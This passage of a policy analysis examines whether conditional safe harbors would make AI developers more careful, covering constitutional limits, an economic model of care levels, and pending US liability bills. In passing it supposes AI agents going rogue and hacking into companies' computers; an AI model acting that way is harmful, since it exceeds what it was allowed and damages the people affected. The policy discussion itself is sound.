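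A company that had scanned for years before the law could more easily show that it had its own reasons for scanning than one that started in order to qualify for immunity. So the evidence most at risk of exclusion would come from the companies whose behavior the law had changed. Courts might still admit it in early cases, because they often excuse police who rely in good faith on a statute. Ackerman eventually lost for a similar reason.

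The same problem could affect AI developers if best practices included searching private conversations for weapons plans and reporting them to the police. Testing the model doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't involve searching a user's files.

### Private bodies that write the rules

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. It has since allowed private bodies to help federal agencies as long as the agencies make the decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company estimates how much telecommunications carriers must pay to subsidize phone and internet service. Six justices agreed that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission enough guidance and that the company only advised the commission.

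ITIF's safe harbor would be harder to defend, because no agency could reject the industry's standard. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down a private horseracing authority's power to write rules because the FTC could not overrule its policy choices. Congress soon gave the FTC the power to overrule them. ITIF kept officials out on purpose, but a law becomes harder to defend under the Constitution the more it insulates a private body from politics.

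Supporters could reply that the standard doesn't bind anyone because joining a safe harbor is voluntary. That is a good answer to a company's complaint, but a weak one to an injured person who never chose the scheme and loses a claim because of a standard that no official approved.

The federal delegation cases concern the powers of Congress, so they don't govern Ohio's bill. The injured truck driver could rely on Ohio's constitution, which promises a remedy for injuries. He could also point out that an inspector's new requirements would take effect before the attorney general had reviewed them. He might still lose, since Ohio's highest court has upheld legislative limits on injury claims, including caps on damages.

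### Drafting around the problems

| Type of condition | Strongest challenge | Drafting that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Content practices | It penalizes a platform's editorial choices | Cover only unlawful material and neutral procedures; leave out political balance |
| Scanning | It makes the company a government agent | Reward prompt handling of reports; let companies qualify fully without scanning private files |
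| Disclosure | It compels opinions, not just facts about a product | Require test results and known failures; let developers withhold instructions on political subjects and other firms' documents |
| Safety certification | A private body decides who can sue | Have an agency approve each standard before it takes effect, with power to change it; avoid scoring a chatbot's opinions |

A disclosure condition limited to test results and known failures would probably survive, especially if firms received new protection in return. A scanning condition is the hardest to make constitutional, because its supporters usually want the results to reach the police.

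Congress should also specify what happens if a court strikes down a condition. In the climate case, the trial judge must now decide whether the valid reporting rules can stand without the invalid ones. Under a conditional immunity law, striking only the condition could let companies keep their immunity without meeting it, while striking the immunity as well could leave even careful companies unprotected. If the RISE Act lost its disclosure duties but kept its immunity, patients would be worse off than with no act.

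## Would a safe harbor make AI firms more careful than ordinary liability does?

A safe harbor could make AI products more dangerous even if it holds up in court. A company that can't lose a lawsuit has no financial reason to take precautions beyond those that earn its immunity. But a company that already expects to escape most lawsuits may take more precautions to qualify for a safe harbor than it takes now. The effect depends mainly on how much of the harm from its products an AI developer would expect to pay for without a safe harbor.

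### Liability and fixed standards

Economists treat liability as a price. A company that must pay for accidents will spend a dollar on safety whenever that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability). Nobody has to tell the company which precautions to take. Under a fixed standard, the company must take the listed precautions whether or not anyone gets hurt.

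Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety standards set by regulators. Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it is cheap to run because courts act only after an accident. Standards work better when a company couldn't afford to pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source. Shavell thought that many risks call for both. He also argued that meeting a regulator's standard should not automatically excuse a company from liability, because companies would then ignore worthwhile precautions that the standard left out.

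A safe harbor is an excuse of that kind, so Shavell's argument counts against it, at least where liability works reasonably well.

### One developer, three levels of care

Suppose a developer's AI agent could cause a $1 billion accident. Low care costs nothing and leaves the risk at 2 percent. Standard care costs $4 million and cuts the risk to 1 percent. High care costs $9 million and cuts it to 0.2 percent. The table gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

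| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Developer's total if it pays for all harm | Developer's total if it pays for 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Standard | 4 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| High | 9 | 2 | 11 | 9.6 |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If the developer expects to pay in full, high care is its cheapest option, at a total of $11 million. If Congress then offers complete immunity for standard care, the developer can spend $4 million and owe nothing else. It therefore drops from high care to standard care, and the expected harm rises from $2 million to $10 million.

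If the developer expects to pay only 30 percent of the harm, low care is its cheapest option, at $6 million. The same safe harbor now improves safety, because complying with it costs the developer only $4 million. But a safe harbor that required high care would attract nobody, because complying would cost $9 million, more than the developer expects to lose without it.

The 30 percent could arise if four in five victims discover that an AI system was involved, three-quarters of those sue, and half of those win. It could also arise if every victim wins but the developer has only $300 million to pay them. A large lab and a start-up selling similar products could therefore face very different incentives under the same law.

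Other percentages give other results:

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Care with no safe harbor | Care with a safe harbor at standard care | Care with a safe harbor at high care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 percent | Low | Low | Low |
| 20 to 40 percent | Low | Standard | Low |
| 40 to 50 percent | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| 50 to 62.5 percent | Standard | Standard | High |
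| Over 62.5 percent | High | Standard | High |

A safe harbor at standard care raises safety only in the second row. In the third and fourth rows, it takes away victims' claims without changing how careful the developer is, and in the last row it lowers safety. A safe harbor at high care never lowers safety in this example, but it has no effect when liability is weak.

These results assume that certification is free and always accurate. At 30 percent, the safe harbor saves the developer only $2 million, so the developer wouldn't join if certification cost more.

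The condition also has to reduce the risk. Suppose a law gave developers complete immunity if they spent $500,000 publishing some documents, and set no minimum level of care. A developer that would otherwise face full liability would publish the documents and drop from high care to low, and the expected harm would rise tenfold. The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 were not quite this lax. Both left developers liable for recklessness, and customers who read the documents might avoid a dangerous product. But the example shows why it is risky to grant immunity in return for disclosure.

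Victims as a group can gain from a safe harbor even though it pays them nothing. At 30 percent, low care causes $20 million of expected harm and the developer pays $6 million of it, which leaves victims to bear $14 million. With the safe harbor set at standard care, they bear all the expected harm, but it is only $10 million. A legislature might want to pair the immunity with a compensation fund for the people who are still injured.

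A law that required standard care and left liability unchanged would do at least as well as a safe harbor in both cases. The developer that expected to pay in full would still choose high care. The one that expected to pay 30 percent would take standard care because it had to, and would still owe victims their 30 percent. So the economic case for a safe harbor is strongest where the government can't or won't impose the standard directly.

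### Negligence and insurance

Most people injured by an AI product would probably have to prove negligence, so a developer that took reasonable care would owe them nothing. Under one common test, a developer is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Moving from standard care to high care costs $5 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, so a court using that test would require high care. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm if it took less care would comply, because its total cost would be $9 million instead of $14 million or $20 million.

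Courts also look at what other companies do. If a court would accept standard care as reasonable because the rest of the industry does no more, the developer would do no more either. A safe harbor set at standard care would then leave the developer's behavior unchanged. The safe harbor would lower care only if courts would otherwise have required more.

Negligence law has the same problem as a safe harbor when victims rarely collect. If they collect 30 percent of the time, a developer would rather risk $6 million in liability than spend $9 million on the high care a strict court demands. If the court demanded only standard care, the developer would spend the $4 million that standard care costs.

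In practice, a developer doesn't know what level of care a jury will expect. Suppose it would have to pay damages in full and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a jury would require high care. Standard care would then cost it $4 million plus 60 percent of $10 million in liability, or $10 million in all, so it would spend $9 million on high care instead. A published safe harbor at standard care would remove the uncertainty, and the developer would take fewer precautions.

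Uncertainty can also drive useful products off the market, which is the argument Lummis made for the RISE Act. If the agent would earn $12 million before safety and liability costs, it is worth selling when those costs are $11 million. But a developer that feared verdicts of twice the real harm would expect to spend $13 million and might withdraw it. Immunity, however, can keep a bad product on the market. An agent that earned only $6 million would be profitable under a safe harbor that cost $4 million, even though it exposed other people to $10 million of expected harm.

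Insurance changes these incentives little if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Ignoring its own costs, the insurer would charge about $20 million, $10 million or $2 million for the three levels of care, from lowest to highest, and the developer would still do best with high care. If the insurer can't see how careful each developer is, it has to charge them all the same, and an insured developer gains nothing by being careful.

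An insurer that inspects its customers does much the same job as a certifier, but it loses money if it passes a dangerous product. The paid auditors in Gujarat had no such financial reason to report accurately. If insurers were willing to sell the policies, compulsory insurance would also help with the start-up that has only $300 million, because the insurer would pay the rest of the claim and would charge for the full risk.

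### How much do AI developers expect to pay?

Supporters of safe harbors tend to think that AI liability is too weak to protect people or too unpredictable for companies to plan around. Critics think liability is the main thing that makes developers careful. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of developers' care comes from liability, and the evidence is mixed.

The Trump administration favors liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). If Congress followed their advice against new rules but also gave AI developers immunity, little would be left to restrain those developers.

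Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to make AI firms careful. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be. The customer's instructions shape what the agent does, so the developer and the customer can blame each other. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it is still legally unsettled whether a developer must keep its models from helping to cause harm.

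Causation is easier to prove in some cases than in others. Wolf River Electric can ask its former customers why they canceled. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting will find it harder to prove, because the gunman made his own decision to kill. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the victim may be able to tell from the logs what it did, but still has to show that the developer was careless, and the evidence for that is mostly in the developer's own files.

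Several plaintiffs have nevertheless got past the first stage, including Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI and Google, and Robby Starbuck, who sued Google. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement suggests that the companies saw a real risk of losing, or at least of a damaging trial. But it set no precedent, and other developers can't learn from it what a court would have expected of them.

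In the best-known large payment by an AI developer, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over its use of pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Copyright law lets owners claim a fixed range of damages without proving what they lost. A person injured by a chatbot's bad advice has to prove every part of the loss, so the settlement is weak evidence about injury claims.

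Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The exclusions suggest that insurers expect some claims but can't yet price them. Losing cover would give a rich developer another reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for accidents itself, but for a start-up's victims it would mostly mean collecting less.

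Companies' behavior also suggests that liability worries them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that build on their models. Developers would have little reason to do this if they expected to pay nothing.

Liability may matter most where other checks are weak. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) worries about Illinois's audit law, under which developers hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects that auditors will eventually compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and that only the "uncertain prospect" of lawsuits will discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves without scrutiny. A safe harbor that accepted those audits as grounds for immunity would remove that deterrent.

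This evidence suggests that the share of the harm's cost a developer expects to pay varies widely. A rich developer whose chatbot injures an identifiable person may well expect to pay much of it, and a safe harbor that required only the industry's usual level of care could make that developer less careful. A start-up, or a developer whose product does a little damage to many people who never find out why, probably expects to pay little. So does any developer facing a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. A safe harbor could make these developers more careful, but so would a direct requirement, and to guard against a catastrophe, either would have to require much more care than the industry usually takes.

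### Bills that would make liability stronger

Several proposals take the opposite approach to a safe harbor and try to raise the share that developers pay.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". This standard is less strict than it sounds, because someone who blames the design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

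The bill would make causation easier to prove. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes could not fully explain it. This might help the truck driver hit by a verified forklift in Ohio, since a driverless forklift that works properly doesn't usually run into people.

A court could consider compliance with safety rules as evidence for the developer, but it could still find the product defective. A product that broke an applicable safety law or regulation would automatically count as defective for the risks the rule addressed. This approach is close to Shavell's view.

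Developers would get a few ordinary defenses. They would not be liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification of the product, or for failing to warn about an obvious risk (the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to minors). Companies that use AI products would get more protection. If the developer was present and able to pay, a court would have to dismiss the company using the product from the case, unless that company had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or could not be brought into court, the company using the product could have to pay instead. Businesses would have a reason, then, to check whether a start-up had enough money or insurance before buying its product.

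The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limited a developer's liability, and states could still pass stronger protections. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. That would help existing victims but couldn't change how careful developers had been before the law passed. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of mostly Republican state legislators and businesses.

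Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combines a similar product liability title with many other proposals. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, and it would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Developers of advanced AI that refused to take part in federal evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

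The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, would also impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. They would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the FTC would write rules on "minimum reasonable safeguards". Those rules would resemble the best practices in a safe harbor, but the duty of care does not include immunity for developers that follow them. Repealing Section 230 would matter mainly to companies that host users' posts, and a conditional scheme would then have no immunity to offer them unless Congress created a new one.

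The strictest proposal, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is a model bill for state legislatures that covers only catastrophes. A developer would be liable, without proof of carelessness or a defect, if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempts universities, users and the businesses that deploy the models. SB 3444 would have given developers a liability shield for many of the same events.

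The bill text from the Future of Life Institute (2026) declares the development and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", modeled on the law of blasting, under which a company that uses explosives generally pays for the damage even if it was careful. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, who could then seek a share from the others. A company that released its model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

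In the worked example, this bill would push a rich developer toward high care. It would have less effect on a developer with only $300 million, which can't lose more than it has, although sharing liability among developers would help when one of them is rich. The bill also can't fully deter an event large enough to bankrupt every company involved. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply ordinary product liability to frontier models and treat their developers as manufacturers.

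In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties matter because they never agreed to a developer's terms of service and often can't tell which model attacked them. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

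A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed making both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Edward Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Nextgov, 2026). The senators behind the proposal argued that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties can deter even a company that can't pay damages, because its executives can still go to prison.

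### Federal standards that might limit lawsuits

Two other federal proposals concentrate on preventing catastrophes, and their effect on liability depends on which state laws they displace.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the design duty, or whether the bill would displace the negligence claims they can bring today. If it displaced those claims without letting victims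 sue under the new duty, developers would get immunity even if the bill didn't call it a safe harbor.

Congress can avoid this by exempting generally applicable laws. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act, has such an exemption, as Bullock explains. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it should remain in force.

Anthropic (2026) opposed safe harbors in its June policy framework, writing that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The company later circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said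 that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk threshold does not absolve companies.

The draft would protect developers in a different way, by making their models harder to block. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims could still seek damages afterward, but if a catastrophe caused more harm than any company could pay for, damages would be a poor substitute for stopping the model in time. This protection may therefore matter more than a shield from lawsuits would.

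The evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them, so their reports would be a bad basis for immunity if a later Congress added it. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Proposal | Protection for developers | Where it stands |
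|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Ordinary defenses only; compliance with safety rules is evidence, not a shield | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | No safe harbor reported; repeals Section 230 after two years | Released as a discussion draft in March 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | None; adds to existing claims | Published in July 2026 as a model for states |
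| CLAIM Act | None reported; makes suits easier | Released as a draft in October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Unclear; might displace some state claims | No text as of mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | No immunity from damages; limits on orders to block a model | Under revision since October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump would still have to sign them, and he may accept the liability bills more readily than the testing ones because his administration has said it prefers liability to new rules.
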